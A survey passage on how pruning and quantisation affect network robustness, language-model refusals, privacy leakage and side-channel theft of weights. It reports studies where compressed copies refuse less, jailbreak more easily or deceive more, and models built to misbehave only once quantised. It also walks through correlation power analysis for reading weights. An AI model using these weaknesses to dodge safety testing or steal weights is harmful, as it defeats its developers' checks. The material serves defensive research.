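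Ye and colleagues compared this with adversarially training a small network from scratch. They varied the width, the number of filters in every layer. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of weights. Each entry in the table gives accuracy on clean images, then on attacked ones, in per cent. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Width | MNIST, trained at this width | MNIST, pruned from width 8 | CIFAR-10, trained at this width | CIFAR-10, pruned from width 8 |
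|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.4 / 11.4 | 97.3 / 92.2 | 57.2 / 34.4 | 64.5 / 38.0 |
| 2 | 11.4 / 11.4 | 98.3 / 93.9 | 71.2 / 42.5 | 73.4 / 43.2 |
| 4 | 98.2 / 91.4 | 98.9 / 94.3 | 77.4 / 45.0 | 78.1 / 45.5 |
| 8 | 98.9 / 93.5 | – | 77.3 / 47.3 | – |

The two smallest MNIST networks learned nothing from adversarial training. Their 11.4% accuracy is what a network gets by answering "1" to every image. With ordinary training, the smallest one classified 98.3% of clean images correctly but none of the attacked ones. So it was large enough to classify digits, though apparently too small to learn robustness directly. Ye and colleagues tried seven ways of choosing its starting weights, with ten runs each, and nearly every run failed. But when they pruned a larger network to the same size, it had 92.2% robust accuracy, so a network this small can be robust, and the difficulty was in training it.

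This evidence supports pruning as a way to obtain a small robust network, but does not show that pruning adds robustness. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell from 47.3% to 38.0% as the width decreased from 8 to 1. The slight gains on MNIST may be real, since pruning can reduce overfitting, but the attacks in training took only 40 steps on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10, whereas Stutz and colleagues used up to 5,000.

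*HYDRA* (Sehwag, Wang and colleagues, 2020) changed how the developer decides which weights to remove. The usual method removes the weights closest to zero, assuming they matter least. HYDRA gives every weight an importance score, runs the network with only the highest-scoring weights, attacks it, and adjusts the scores to reduce the error. After 20 passes through the training data, it permanently removes the low-scoring weights and trains the remaining ones further. The scores start in proportion to the weights. When they started at random, the pruned network was often no better than a small one trained from scratch.

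The table gives the robust accuracy in per cent. The limit per pixel was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Weights removed | CIFAR-10, smallest weights | CIFAR-10, HYDRA | SVHN, smallest weights | SVHN, HYDRA | ImageNet, smallest weights | ImageNet, HYDRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.1 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| 90% | 53.8 | 55.2 | 59.4 | 62.8 | – | – |
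| 95% | 48.8 | 54.2 | 53.4 | 59.8 | 19.6 | 21.4 |
| 99% | 36.1 | 47.3 | 45.3 | 52.4 | 9.8 | 13.0 |

On CIFAR-10, HYDRA could remove 95% of the weights while losing 3 percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, the same pruning reduced robust accuracy by a third and clean accuracy from 60.2% to 47.1%. Rounding the pruned networks' weights to 8 bits reduced both accuracies by less than half a percentage point. Sehwag and colleagues also tested the networks against a stronger set of attacks, including some that do not use gradients, and found the same trend.

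These figures come from removing individual weights. Removing whole filters speeds up a network more reliably but reduces robust accuracy much more. When Sehwag and colleagues removed half the filters of a CIFAR-10 network, its robust accuracy fell from 51% to 34.7% with the usual method and to 38.0% with HYDRA.

Sehwag and colleagues took a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training and no robust accuracy, removed half its weights and left the rest unchanged. The pruned network had a robust accuracy of 43.5%. They had used attacked images to choose which weights to keep, so the selection was itself a form of adversarial training, and the result doesn't show that pruning alone produces robustness. They noted that earlier attempts to make networks robust by pruning either failed at high pruning rates or appeared to work only until tested with an adaptive attack.

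### How small errors grow in a quantised network

Quantisation seems a more natural defence than pruning because rounding erases small differences, but it can also enlarge them. Suppose a layer rounds its values to whole numbers. If an attacker moves a value from 2.3 to 2.4, the layer still outputs 2. If the attacker moves it to 2.6, the layer outputs 3, so rounding has turned a change of 0.3 into a change of 1.

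Rounding a layer's output helps only while the differences caused by altering the input are small, and these usually grow as they pass through the network. If each of ten layers enlarges a difference by half, it ends up 58 times as large. *Defensive Quantization* (Lin, Gan and Han, 2019) measured this in a CIFAR-10 network whose first layer rounded its output to 3 bits. Rounding reduced the effect of altering the image by up to about 3 brightness steps, but magnified the effect of larger changes.

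Their remedy is to stop the growth. They add this penalty to the usual training loss:

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_{l}\lVert W_l^{T}W_l - I\rVert^2$$

Here $W_l$ is the weight matrix of layer $l$, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\beta$ sets the strength. When $W_l^{T}W_l$ equals $I$, the layer does not amplify a change in its input. The Lipschitz constant of the whole network is at most the product of the layers' constants, so if none exceeds 1, the change stays small enough for rounding to absorb.

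Lin and colleagues attacked networks that store their intermediate results with different numbers of bits. The attack took a single step of 8/255 per pixel.

| Bits | Ordinary, clean accuracy | Ordinary, under attack | With the penalty, clean accuracy | With the penalty, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 94.8% | 39.3% | 95.9% | 49.1% |
| 5 | 94.7% | 30.2% | 95.8% | 51.8% |
| 4 | 93.9% | 19.0% | 95.8% | 49.8% |
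| 3 | 92.8% | 14.1% | 95.6% | 51.3% |
| 1 | 42.0% | 9.0% | 95.8% | 51.3% |

Rounding to 5 bits without the penalty hardly affected clean accuracy but lowered accuracy under attack by 9 points. With the penalty, rounding helped slightly. Most of the gain came from the penalty, which raised the full-precision network's accuracy under attack from 39.3% to 49.1%.

Even that gain nearly vanished under a stronger attack, which took ten small steps instead of one large step. The defended network's accuracy was 4%, compared with 1% for an unprotected network. The defence was more useful when added to adversarial training, where it raised accuracy under the ten-step attack from 44% to 50%.

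Lin and colleagues also retested an earlier defence that rounds values after compressing them with the tanh function. A network with this defence and adversarial training had 71.0% accuracy when the attacker had full access to it, but only 61.6% on adversarial examples made for a different network. An attacker with full access could have used those examples too, so the 71.0% figure overstated the network's robustness. The rounding had made the gradient useless to the attacker without removing the weakness. Without rounding, the same kind of network had 65.6% accuracy on the examples made for a different network.

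### Later results on compressed networks

*Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023), a review of work from this period, similarly concludes that compression can preserve robustness if the developer trains for robustness at the same time, but that naive compression may reduce it. More recent work offers an explanation for part of this loss.

Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, argue that networks are easier to attack when a few neurons or directions dominate, the same property that makes them easy to compress. If a few neurons account for most of a layer's total weight, a developer can remove the others with little loss of accuracy, and developers often train networks to have this property. Suppose a layer responds to changes in 100 independent directions and multiplies a change in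 any of them by 1, so that the squares of these factors sum to 100. If training concentrates the same total in four directions, the factor for each is 5, and an attacker who pushes the input in one of those directions has five times the effect.

In tests on several kinds of image network, robust accuracy fell each time the pressure towards compressibility was increased, even before anything was removed from the network. Adversarial training raised robustness overall but did not remove the effect. When a network trained on one set of images was frozen and only its last layer was retrained for another set, the weakness carried over. Compressible networks were also more vulnerable to universal adversarial examples, in which one fixed change works on many images.

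Barsbey and colleagues found that an ordinary network was more robust than a compressible one with little pruning. As they pruned more, the ordinary network lost its accuracy much sooner, which made the compressible one the better choice for a developer who has to prune heavily. They reduced the damage by pruning each layer according to how much it could lose, instead of taking the same share from every layer, and by training the strongest filters to have similar strengths. They also cite systematic benchmarks in which pruning methods designed for robustness had only marginal advantages over simpler ones, which weakens the case for methods like HYDRA.

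Compression does not always do harm. *AERIAL* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) compressed networks that read brain signals and reported results for nine people. One network's accuracy under attack was 22–24% whether it was uncompressed, pruned of half its weights or quantised to 8 bits. Such mild compression also preserved clean accuracy.

### Model size and adversarial training in language models

Larger language models are not automatically harder to fool. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* tested attacks on models of different sizes in classification tasks such as spotting spam. Without explicit safety training, the larger models were not consistently more robust. With adversarial training, they needed fewer attacked examples to reach a given robustness, but more computation overall, because a large model uses more to process each example. This fits the law of robustness, in which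 greater size makes it possible for a model to be robust but does not make it robust by itself.

When the attacker and the defender both doubled their computation, the paper found that the attacker's success rate rose at every model size tested. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and the paper extrapolates that larger models with adversarial training might give the defender the advantage in the long run. A developer who compresses a model to save computation would be moving in the opposite direction, towards sizes that favour the attacker more.

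### What pruning removes from a language model

Pruning can make a language model more or less willing to help with harmful requests, depending on which weights are removed. Training a model to refuse may change only a small part of it. Dashtbani (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, starts from the finding that removing a few safety-critical neurons can substantially undermine refusal. His defence gradually removes such neurons while training the model to behave safely without them, so that refusal comes to depend on more of the network. In tests on four models, this reduced the success rate of some attacks, including ordinary jailbreaks that do not alter the weights, by up to 90%. It also largely preserved general ability.

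*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports the opposite effect. The experimenters removed weights that contribute to harmful answers, while limiting how much accuracy the model could lose on trivia questions. When an attacker forced the pruned models to begin their replies as if they were complying, models with safety training produced less harmful text and refused more often, while models without it refused less often. In some of the models with safety training, the reduction in harmful text persisted even after the experimenters disabled refusal.

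Neither result covers pruning done only to save memory, without targeting either group of weights. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026), a review, argues that such pruning preserves general reasoning but makes jailbreaks easier. Its explanation is that a model with fewer weights represents jailbreaks and legitimate requests more similarly, so it is worse at telling them apart. If the review is right, the standard ability tests developers run after pruning would not reveal the problem.

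### What rounding does to refusals

People who run language models on their own computers usually use 4-bit copies, often made by someone other than the developer. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether a copy that still gives good answers is also safe. The study measured quality and safety for 51 combinations of model and precision, using six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine combinations, quality stayed within 2 percentage points of the original or improved, while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points.

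The worst case was a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. Its main quality score rose by 8.5 points while its refusal rate fell by 68 points. Seven of the nine cases came from AWQ and GPTQ, two common 4-bit methods that accounted for only 11 of the 51 combinations. Q4_K_M, another 4-bit format, never changed the refusal rate by more than 2.7 points. Language models judged all the answers, but all nine cases remained when Kadadekar had a second model relabel 11,470 of them.

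Four-bit copies can also refuse more than the original. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, and two of them shifted in opposite directions:

| Model | Test | Harmful or compliant replies, original | The same, 4-bit copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 562 harmful requests, with the start of a compliant reply supplied | 18.0% | 24.2% |
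| Llama-3.2-3B | 400 jailbreak prompts | 45.0% | 34.8% |

The Llama copy also refused more harmless requests that were written like jailbreaks, so it had not become better at recognising harm. The third model showed no significant shift in either test. The increase for Qwen was 19.4 points when measured by human labels, with a wide margin of error. It was only 6.2 points when measured by the automatic judge, probably because the judge missed many replies that had begun to comply when the length limit cut them off.

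Rounding also changes many individual answers while barely changing the overall rate of harmful replies. Replies from an 8-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B were labelled differently from the original's on 9.6% of the requests, or about 54, but the rate of harmful replies changed by only 0.7 percentage points. A few examples of a copy answering a question that the original refused are therefore weak evidence that quantisation made it less safe. Kaya avoided relying on such examples by comparing rates on the same prompts and using the 8-bit copy to show how much change to expect from rounding that should not matter.

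He then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect. Shuffling the 4-bit rounding errors among the weights, or replacing them with random noise, moved the rate up or down by a few points, with an average change near zero. Reversing the sign of every real error reversed the shift, and scaling the errors up or down changed its size almost in proportion. The effect therefore comes from the particular pattern of rounding errors in a copy. Studies may disagree because two methods with the same number of bits can produce different patterns.

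The two papers report different results even for the same model and method, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 quantised with AWQ. Kadadekar's copy refused 23 points less often than the original, while Kaya's showed no comparable weakening. Kadadekar used plain harmful requests and Kaya used mainly jailbreaks, and they made or obtained their copies differently. Both found that Q4_K_M caused little change, though one of the six models Kadadekar tested in that format failed his safety checks.

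Rounding can also affect behaviours other than refusal. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) found that 4-bit rounding made a model more likely to deceive and to comply with harmful requests, and that deception was more sensitive to the rounding. The model still followed clear instructions reliably, but its performance on vaguer requests from real users fell much further.

### Copies that misbehave by design

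These changes in safety were accidents, but someone can also cause them on purpose. As Kaya notes, earlier researchers built models that behave well at full precision and misbehave once quantised. This is possible because rounding discards information. With steps of 0.01, the weights 0.236 and 0.244 both become 0.24, so two models that behave differently can become identical when quantised. Someone who tests the full-precision model and then compresses it would have tested a different model from the one they run. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) presents a practical attack on pruning, so the risk applies there too.

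Anyone who deploys a compressed model therefore has to test that version for safety, even if they trust the tests of the original. In 2022 the NCSC advised measuring robustness before and after pruning, though it later dropped this advice. Following it would cover the safety testing if developers also measured refusals and other safety behaviour.

Kadadekar proposes a quick check for deciding which compressed copies to test fully first. It is based on how a copy's refusals are worded, because copies that had lost their safety training tended to begin refusals with longer and more varied wording. The check flagged all nine dangerous combinations and a borderline one, and cleared about half of the compressed copies. But Kadadekar tuned it on the same data, so it may miss cases elsewhere. An attacker could also deliberately prepare a model whose refusals look normal on ordinary test questions.

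### Memorised training data

Compression might also reduce the risk of membership inference, because a compressed network has less capacity to memorise individual records. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether pruned or quantised models leak less information about who was in the training data.

One reason is that pruning usually involves further training. Suppose a network classifies 100% of its training records and 90% of new records correctly, and an attacker guesses that a record was in the training set whenever the network classifies it correctly. If half the records are from the training set, the attacker is right about all of those and 10% of the new ones, or 55% overall. If pruning lowers the network's accuracy to 92% on training records and 88% on new ones, the attacker's success rate falls to 52%. The developer will probably then retrain the network on the same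 records to restore its accuracy. If that brings accuracy to 99% and 87%, the attacker's success rate rises to 56%, slightly higher than before pruning. Experimenters could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether pruning protects privacy, depending on whether they measure the network before or after retraining.

The effect of compression also depends on how much detail the original network memorised, which is a lot if it badly overfitted its data and almost none if it responds similarly to training records and new ones. Quantisation involves less retraining than pruning, and coarse rounding can blur the small differences in confidence that some attacks use. But it can also lower accuracy, so a fair comparison would need an uncompressed model with the same accuracy.

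Results also depend on the attack. An attack tuned to the original network may fail on a compressed copy simply because the confidence values have shifted. An attacker who knows about the compression can retune the attack on their own compressed models. If the developer has released both versions, the attacker can also compare their answers, which may differ more for unusual records than for typical ones. Someone with a rare medical condition could become easier to identify after compression even if the attack's overall success rate fell, so an experiment has to report the risk for the most exposed people as well as the average.

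## How depth, size and precision affect reading weights from physical signals

Pruning and quantisation may also affect how easily someone with a probe can read a model's weights from the device it runs on. The evidence so far suggests that compressing a model does not help to protect it. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, simulated this kind of attack on trained networks. The number of measurements the attacker needed depended mainly on how many layers the network had, and hardly at all on how many weights, so a shallow network is easier to copy than a deep one.

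### Guessing one weight at a time

The attack is called correlation power analysis, and researchers developed it to steal cryptographic keys. It works because a chip uses a little energy each time a stored bit flips between 0 and 1. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results one at a time, keeping a running sum in a register, a small store inside the processor:

$$z_i = z_{i-1} + w_i x_i, \qquad z_0 = 0$$

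The attacker knows the inputs $x_i$ and wants the weights $w_i$. The usual assumption is that the power drawn at step $i$ rises with the number of bits that flip when $z_i$ replaces $z_{i-1}$, which is called the Hamming distance between the two. The attack then goes as follows:

1. Run the model on many known inputs and record a trace each time.
2. Guess a value for the weight and calculate the running sum it would produce for each input.
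3. Count the bits that would flip, which gives a predicted signal for every trace.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the measured signals. It is 1 if they rise and fall exactly in step and 0 if they have no linear relationship.
5. Repeat this for every possible value, keep the one with the highest correlation, and use it to calculate the running sum for the next weight.

After finishing a layer, the attacker can calculate its outputs, which are the inputs to the next layer, and continue from there.

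Suppose a neuron's first two weights are 5 and 67, each stored as a signed 8-bit number, and the first input is 1, 3, 5 and 7 in four runs. The first products are 5, 15, 25 and 35. The register starts at zero, so the number of bits that flip is the number of ones in each binary product, which is 2, 4, 3 and 3. If the attacker guesses that the weight is 3, the predicted counts are 2, 2, 4 and 3, which have zero correlation with the actual counts. But a guess of 10 predicts the correct counts, because doubling a binary number only shifts its digits.

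The attacker can avoid this problem by guessing both weights together and looking at the second step. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the second input be 1 in every run:

| First input | Running sum with weights 5 and 67 | Bits that flip at the second step | Running sum with weights 10 and 67 | Bits that flip at the second step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, then 72 | 4 | 10, then 77 | 4 |
| 3 | 15, then 82 | 5 | 30, then 97 | 7 |
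| 5 | 25, then 92 | 3 | 50, then 117 | 4 |
| 7 | 35, then 102 | 3 | 70, then 137 | 6 |

If the device draws 10 units of power plus one for each flipped bit, the attacker measures 14, 15, 13 and 13. The correlation is 1 for the right pair and 0.52 for the wrong one. Doubling both weights would again give the right prediction, but 134 doesn't fit in a signed 8-bit number. A real attacker would vary both inputs and record far more than four runs, because there are 256 × 256 = 65,536 pairs to tell apart and every measurement contains noise.

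Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, carried out this attack on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can configure. They could not recover the first weight alone, because the chip loaded the next input at the same moment, which dominated the signal. When they guessed the first two weights together, they recovered both with about 20,000 traces. The margin was small, with a correlation of about 0.79 for the right pair and 0.77 for the best wrong one. Once those two weights are known, an attacker can guess the rest one at a time.

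### Why deep networks take more traces

Qaiss and colleagues tested whether the attack could recover a whole trained network. They gave their simulated attacker unrealistically good conditions, including knowledge of the architecture and a noise-free count of the flipped bits at every step. The networks classified CIFAR-10 photographs and calculated with 16-bit floating-point numbers. For comparison, they simulated the same attack on AES, a standard cipher.

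| Target | Layers | Weights | Traces needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES key | – | 16 key bytes | fewer than 10 |
| Small network | 8 | about 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | about 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | about 11 million | more than 200,000 |

The AES figure is for recovering the exact key, while the network figures are for making a copy as accurate as the original, which does not require exact weights. Copying the small network took 20,000 traces instead of 5,000 if the attacker could see only how many ones each new sum contained, and not how many bits had flipped.

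VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have similar numbers of weights, but ResNet-18 has almost twice as many layers, and even ten times as many traces were not enough to copy it. The number of weights matters little because each trace records every step of the run, so the attacker can use the same traces for all the weights. Extra weights do add computation. The failed attempt on ResNet-18 took about 2,400 hours of GPU time, which Qaiss and colleagues priced at over $5,000.

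Depth matters because the attack relies on inputs that vary. The attacker tests a guess by checking how its predictions change from one run to the next. If the input to a weight is zero in every run, every guess gives the same prediction and the attacker learns nothing. Values vary less deeper in a network because a classifier has to discard differences between inputs in order to label a thousand different photographs of cats as "cat". ReLU units turn every negative value into zero, and pooling layers keep only the largest of several neighbouring values. A cipher, by contrast, scrambles its data so thoroughly that a wrong guess for the key soon gives predictions unrelated to the measurements.

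Attackers can recover some of the lost variety by choosing which images to feed in and which position in the image to target. In the simulations, real photographs produced more varied values in the deeper layers than random noise did, and the attack made fewer errors. A convolutional layer also applies the same weights at many positions in the image, so the attacker can pick the position where the inputs vary most. Picking the position this way let the attack succeed on VGG-11 with 20,000 traces, while an attack at a fixed position failed even with 40,000.

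Earlier researchers often tested attacks on networks with random weights, which behave differently from trained ones. In one random network, the values grew until they overflowed the 16-bit format, and in another they shrank towards zero. With 10,000 traces and random inputs, the attack got every weight wrong from the fourth or fifth layer of these networks onwards, but it recovered weights from much deeper layers of the trained network.

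Qaiss and colleagues conclude that the number of traces needed grows exponentially with depth, but three networks that also differ in other ways are weak evidence for this. Better evidence comes from within VGG-11, where the second layer took about 500 traces, the third 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000. At that rate, however, the eleventh layer would take several hundred thousand traces, and 20,000 were enough to copy the accuracy of the whole network. In the small network, the third and fifth layers were easier to recover exactly than the second and fourth. Depth clearly makes the attack harder, but the growth is only roughly exponential.

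A developer who shrinks a model by removing layers therefore makes its weights easier to read, while making each layer narrower probably makes little difference. Depth does not protect the whole network, though, because the first layers remain easy to recover. An attacker can tell at which layer recovery begins to fail, because the best guess there no longer stands out from the others. They can then keep the earlier layers and train the rest. Qaiss and colleagues found that this took substantially less labelled data than training a copy from scratch. Adversarial examples made with the partial copy also fooled the original more often. For the small network, examples made with a full copy recovered from 5,000 traces worked about as well as those made with the original's exact weights.

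### Why fewer bits may help the attacker

Integer weights with fewer bits give the attacker fewer values to try: 65,536 for a 16-bit weight, 256 for 8 bits and 16 for 4 bits. Brosch and colleagues argue that this changes only the amount of computation, not whether the attack succeeds, since guessing two 8-bit weights together is like guessing one 16-bit weight.

Floating-point numbers also make the attack harder. Like scientific notation, they store a fixed number of leading digits and an exponent that sets the scale. If a format keeps only three digits, adding either 0.31 or 0.32 to a running sum of 512 leaves it at 512. An attacker trying to tell two nearby weights apart would then get the same prediction for both.

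Qaiss and colleagues measured how often rounding makes the correct weight and the next representable number produce the same result. Rounding in the multiplication alone did this for about 25% of inputs. At the second weight in a sum, rounding in the addition raised the share to about 50%. It approached 100% in long sums, because the running total grows and rounding then removes small differences. As a result, the attack could not recover every weight of the small network exactly, even with 150,000 noise-free traces.

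This protects a model less than it seems to. Rounding that hides a difference from the attacker usually also keeps it from affecting the rest of the network, so a copy with slightly wrong weights can be just as accurate. Small errors also tend to disappear during the attack. When Qaiss and colleagues changed one weight by the smallest possible amount, more than 80% of the running sums returned to their correct values within a few additions.

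Some errors did reduce the copy's accuracy. If all the inputs to a neuron are zero or positive, reversing the sign of all its weights hardly changes the predicted signal, so the attack can recover the weights with the wrong signs. This happened in the last layer of the copies made with 6,000 and 7,000 traces, and their accuracy fell sharply. The attacker can easily correct the error by testing the copy on a few labelled images, finding the class it always gets wrong, and reversing the signs of the weights for that class.

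Quantising a model to 8-bit integers removes the rounding problem for the attacker, because each possible weight then gives a different sum whenever the input is not zero. Qaiss and colleagues suggest that integer models may be easier to attack, but they did not test any. In *Power-Based Attacks on Spatial DNN Accelerators*, Li, Tiwari and Orshansky (2021) wrote that power attacks on 8-bit weights still needed to be studied. Brosch and colleagues showed that such attacks work in some cases. A fair comparison would require attacking the same trained network in both formats.

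Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (*Kraken*, 2026) note that quantisation reveals a little information before the attacker measures anything. Developers often quantise weights in blocks and set each block's scale by its largest weight. If that weight is 0.62, it might be stored as 127, the largest signed 8-bit number. The attacker therefore knows that at least one weight in every block has an extreme value, but not which one.

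The attacker can also find out what precision a model uses. Lomet, Salvador and colleagues (2025), in *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters*, built eight versions of a digit classifier on an FPGA, combining two precisions (4 and 6 bits) with four degrees of parallel processing. They recorded 800 power traces from each version, using a sensor on the same chip, and trained a program to recognise the versions from their traces. It identified the settings from one new trace with over 95% accuracy, and made no errors when they averaged four traces. The attacker had to know the possible versions in advance.

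Higher precision does not necessarily protect a weight either. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) recovered all 32 bits of a floating-point weight on a microcontroller, a small processor like those in household appliances. Trying all 4.3 billion bit patterns would be slow, so they tested rough values first, then refined the best ones. The attack succeeded 99% of the time with 171 traces and every time with 263 or more.

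Their attacker had several advantages. The attacker first recorded 50,000 traces on the same board with known weights, to learn how the board's signal depends on the numbers it handles. They also chose the inputs and recovered only the first weight, when there was no running sum yet to hide small differences. The result therefore doesn't contradict the difficulty Qaiss and colleagues found in recovering weights later in a sum.

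### What pruned networks give away

Pruning removes weights but usually leaves the number of layers unchanged, so it probably does little to increase the number of traces an attacker needs. However, pruning can help hide the architecture, which the attacker has to know before recovering the weights. In older attacks, the attacker worked out the size of each layer from how much data the chip fetched from memory. For example, a layer with 64 filters, each with 3 × 3 weights for each of 32 input channels, has 18,432 weights, and only certain combinations of dimensions give that number. If pruning removes 90% of them, the chip may fetch only about 1,843, from which the attacker can infer much less about the layer's shape.

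According to *SparseLock* (2023), these older attacks fail on pruned networks, but HuffDuff, an attack published in 2023, works on them. It targets sparse accelerators, chips that save time by skipping multiplications by zero. *NeuroPlug* (2024) explains that HuffDuff combines timing measurements with the boundary effect, in which a filter does fewer multiplications at the edge of an image.

If a chip skips multiplications by zero, an attacker can find a filter's width using a row of pixels that are all zero except one. The attacker moves the nonzero pixel inwards from the edge and watches when the number of multiplications stops rising. A filter three pixels wide uses that pixel in two multiplications at the very edge and in three anywhere further in. A filter five pixels wide uses it in three at the edge, four at the next position, and five from the third position on. Pruning makes the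 counts less regular, but they still level off at the same position as long as some of the layer's filters keep their outermost weights.

*NeuroPlug* lists HuffDuff as an attack that recovers the architecture but not the weights. An attacker who knows the architecture can train a substitute of the same design or go on to attack the weights.

The degree of pruning can also show in a device's power use. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (2021), a survey, describes an experiment on a Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer. The experimenters pruned four well-known image networks to different degrees and trained a program to tell them apart from voltage and current traces. It identified the network with 96.5% average accuracy. Choosing among four known designs is much easier than reconstructing an unknown one, though many companies start from a public design.

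Skipping zeros can also reveal a model's answers. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) describes an attack that used the time a network saved by skipping multiplications by zero to predict how the network had classified its inputs.

A pruned network leaves out the same weights in every run, so the attacker can still line up the traces. Skipping a different random set of calculations in each run would make the traces harder to line up, and researchers have tried this as a defence.

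### Attacks on real devices

Recovering an architecture from a real device is usually easier than recovering weights. Different types and sizes of layer produce patterns that may be visible in a few traces, whereas one weight changes the signal only slightly, and the attacker has to repeat the analysis for every weight. Demonstrations on hardware differ greatly in which of the two they recovered:

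| Attack | Device | What it recovered | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSI NN (2019) | Microcontrollers | Architecture and weights of small networks | Software that does one calculation at a time |
| TPUXtract | Google's Edge TPU | Architecture | – |
| BarraCUDA (2025) | Small GPU | Weights in the first two layers | Millions of traces |
| Brosch and colleagues | FPGA | Pairs of 8-bit weights | Few calculations in parallel |
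| Kraken (2026) | Small GPU | All 288 weights in the first of two layers | Attacker chooses the inputs |
| Fillo and colleagues | Microcontroller | One 32-bit weight | 50,000 earlier traces from the same board |

Brosch and colleagues describe CSI NN as showing that an attacker can fully reverse-engineer an unknown network. Qaiss and colleagues, who are more sceptical about this line of work, knew of no attack on such devices that had recovered every layer of a trained network of realistic depth.

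Much of the difficulty comes from noise. In the simulations of the small network, noise with a standard deviation of only four flipped bits raised the number of traces from 5,000 to about 200,000. Qaiss and colleagues estimated the noise on a real device by increasing the simulated noise until their results matched BarraCUDA's, which happened at a standard deviation of 850. At that level, with 12.24 million traces, the simulated attack recovered 86% of the first layer's weights exactly and 76% of the second layer's. Like BarraCUDA, the simulation used random weights. It also gave the attacker the correct values of all earlier weights.

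In a repeat of the test on a trained network, the attacker had to rely on their own earlier guesses. With the same noise and number of traces (more than ten million), the attack recovered only 33.9% of the first layer's weights and 1.7% of the second layer's.

The estimate of 850 comes from one way of measuring and analysing the signal, and attackers can find better ones. Horvath and colleagues did so in Kraken, which used electromagnetic measurements to attack 8-bit weights on an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer with a GPU. The GPU multiplies the same weight by 16 different inputs at once. Earlier attacks predicted the signal from one of these multiplications and treated the others as noise, but Kraken predicts their combined signal. The paper gives the average number of traces needed as 300,000 in one place and 100,000 in another, compared with millions for BarraCUDA. For one weight,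 combining measurements from three moments when the GPU used it reduced the number to just over 10,000.

Kraken also needed control over the inputs. Each stored result depended on four weights, which together have 4.3 billion possible combinations. Horvath and colleagues set three of the four inputs to zero, so only one weight affected the result and they had only 256 values to try. This would be hard in a deeper layer, whose inputs come from the layer before it.

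Parallel processing helped the attacker in Kraken but stopped the attack on the FPGA. Brosch and colleagues could not recover any correct weights from the FPGA when eight or more units ran in parallel, even with 100,000 traces. The units all multiplied the same input by different weights, so an attacker would have had to guess all the weights at once to predict the total signal. Parallel hardware therefore protects weights better when each unit handles a different weight. Even then, an attacker may be able to hold a small probe over part of the chip and pick up signals from only a few units.

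Large language models are much harder targets because they have far more layers than the networks in these experiments. GPT-3, from 2020, has 96. Horvath and colleagues did detect a signal from the weights of Llama 3.2, a language model with 1 billion parameters, using an antenna behind glass and one metre from the graphics card. In each of three parts of the model, they assumed the attacker already knew seven weights and tried to find the eighth from 5,106 possible values. After 2 million traces, the correct value ranked first in one part, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. They consider the attack's practical use limited.

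However, a thief may not need to recover the whole model. Many companies adapt a public language model with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones. The thief can download the public model and needs to extract only the added weights.

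## Skipping calculations at random to hide weights

Correlation power analysis works only if a weight is used at the same moment in every trace and the attacker can predict the running sum at that moment. A device can break both conditions by skipping a different random set of calculations on each run. Ding, Gongye and colleagues (2025), in *MACPruning*, proposed doing this in the first layer of an image classifier, and measured less than 3% extra running time. Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues (2026), in *Double Strike*, then recovered nearly all the important weights they targeted in a small network with this protection, because they could see in the power signal when the device skipped a calculation.

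### Leaving out pixels

The "MAC" in MACPruning stands for multiply-accumulate, the step that adds one weighted input to a neuron's running sum. On each run, the device uses random bits to choose which pixels to skip in the first layer's calculations.

Suppose the products for a neuron's first three pixels are 20, 30 and 12. If the device uses all three, the running sum is 20, then 50, then 62. If it skips the first pixel, the running sum is 30, then 42. An attacker who wants the third weight does not know whether to look at the second step or the third, or what sum to expect there.

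Like Kurian and Aysu, Ding and colleagues protect only the first layer, because an attacker must recover it before moving on to the next. Skipping calculations there also does the least harm, since a classifier can often recognise an object from part of an image. The developer makes the network more tolerant of skipping by training it further on images with missing pixels.

Purely random skipping lost too much accuracy on photographs, so Ding and colleagues added a map of important pixels that the device never skips. To make the map, they put one adjustable number per pixel in front of the trained network. Training adjusts these numbers to keep the classification error low while holding the share of active pixels near a target. They repeat this several times, add up each pixel's scores, and mark the highest-scoring pixels as important.

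Suppose the device should use a share $p$ of all pixels, and a share $q$ of all pixels is important. It always uses the important pixels and uses each remaining pixel with probability $(p-q)/(1-q)$. With $p$ at 0.7 and $q$ at 0.4, that probability is 0.5. In CIFAR-10 photographs, the important pixels were mostly near the centre, where the subject usually is. The device starts its calculations in the top left corner, where fewer pixels are important, so the skipping begins early and disturbs all the calculations that follow.

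These results are for CIFAR-10 at those settings. Each loss is a percentage of the original accuracy, so MobileNetV2 fell from 93.15% to about 91.5%.

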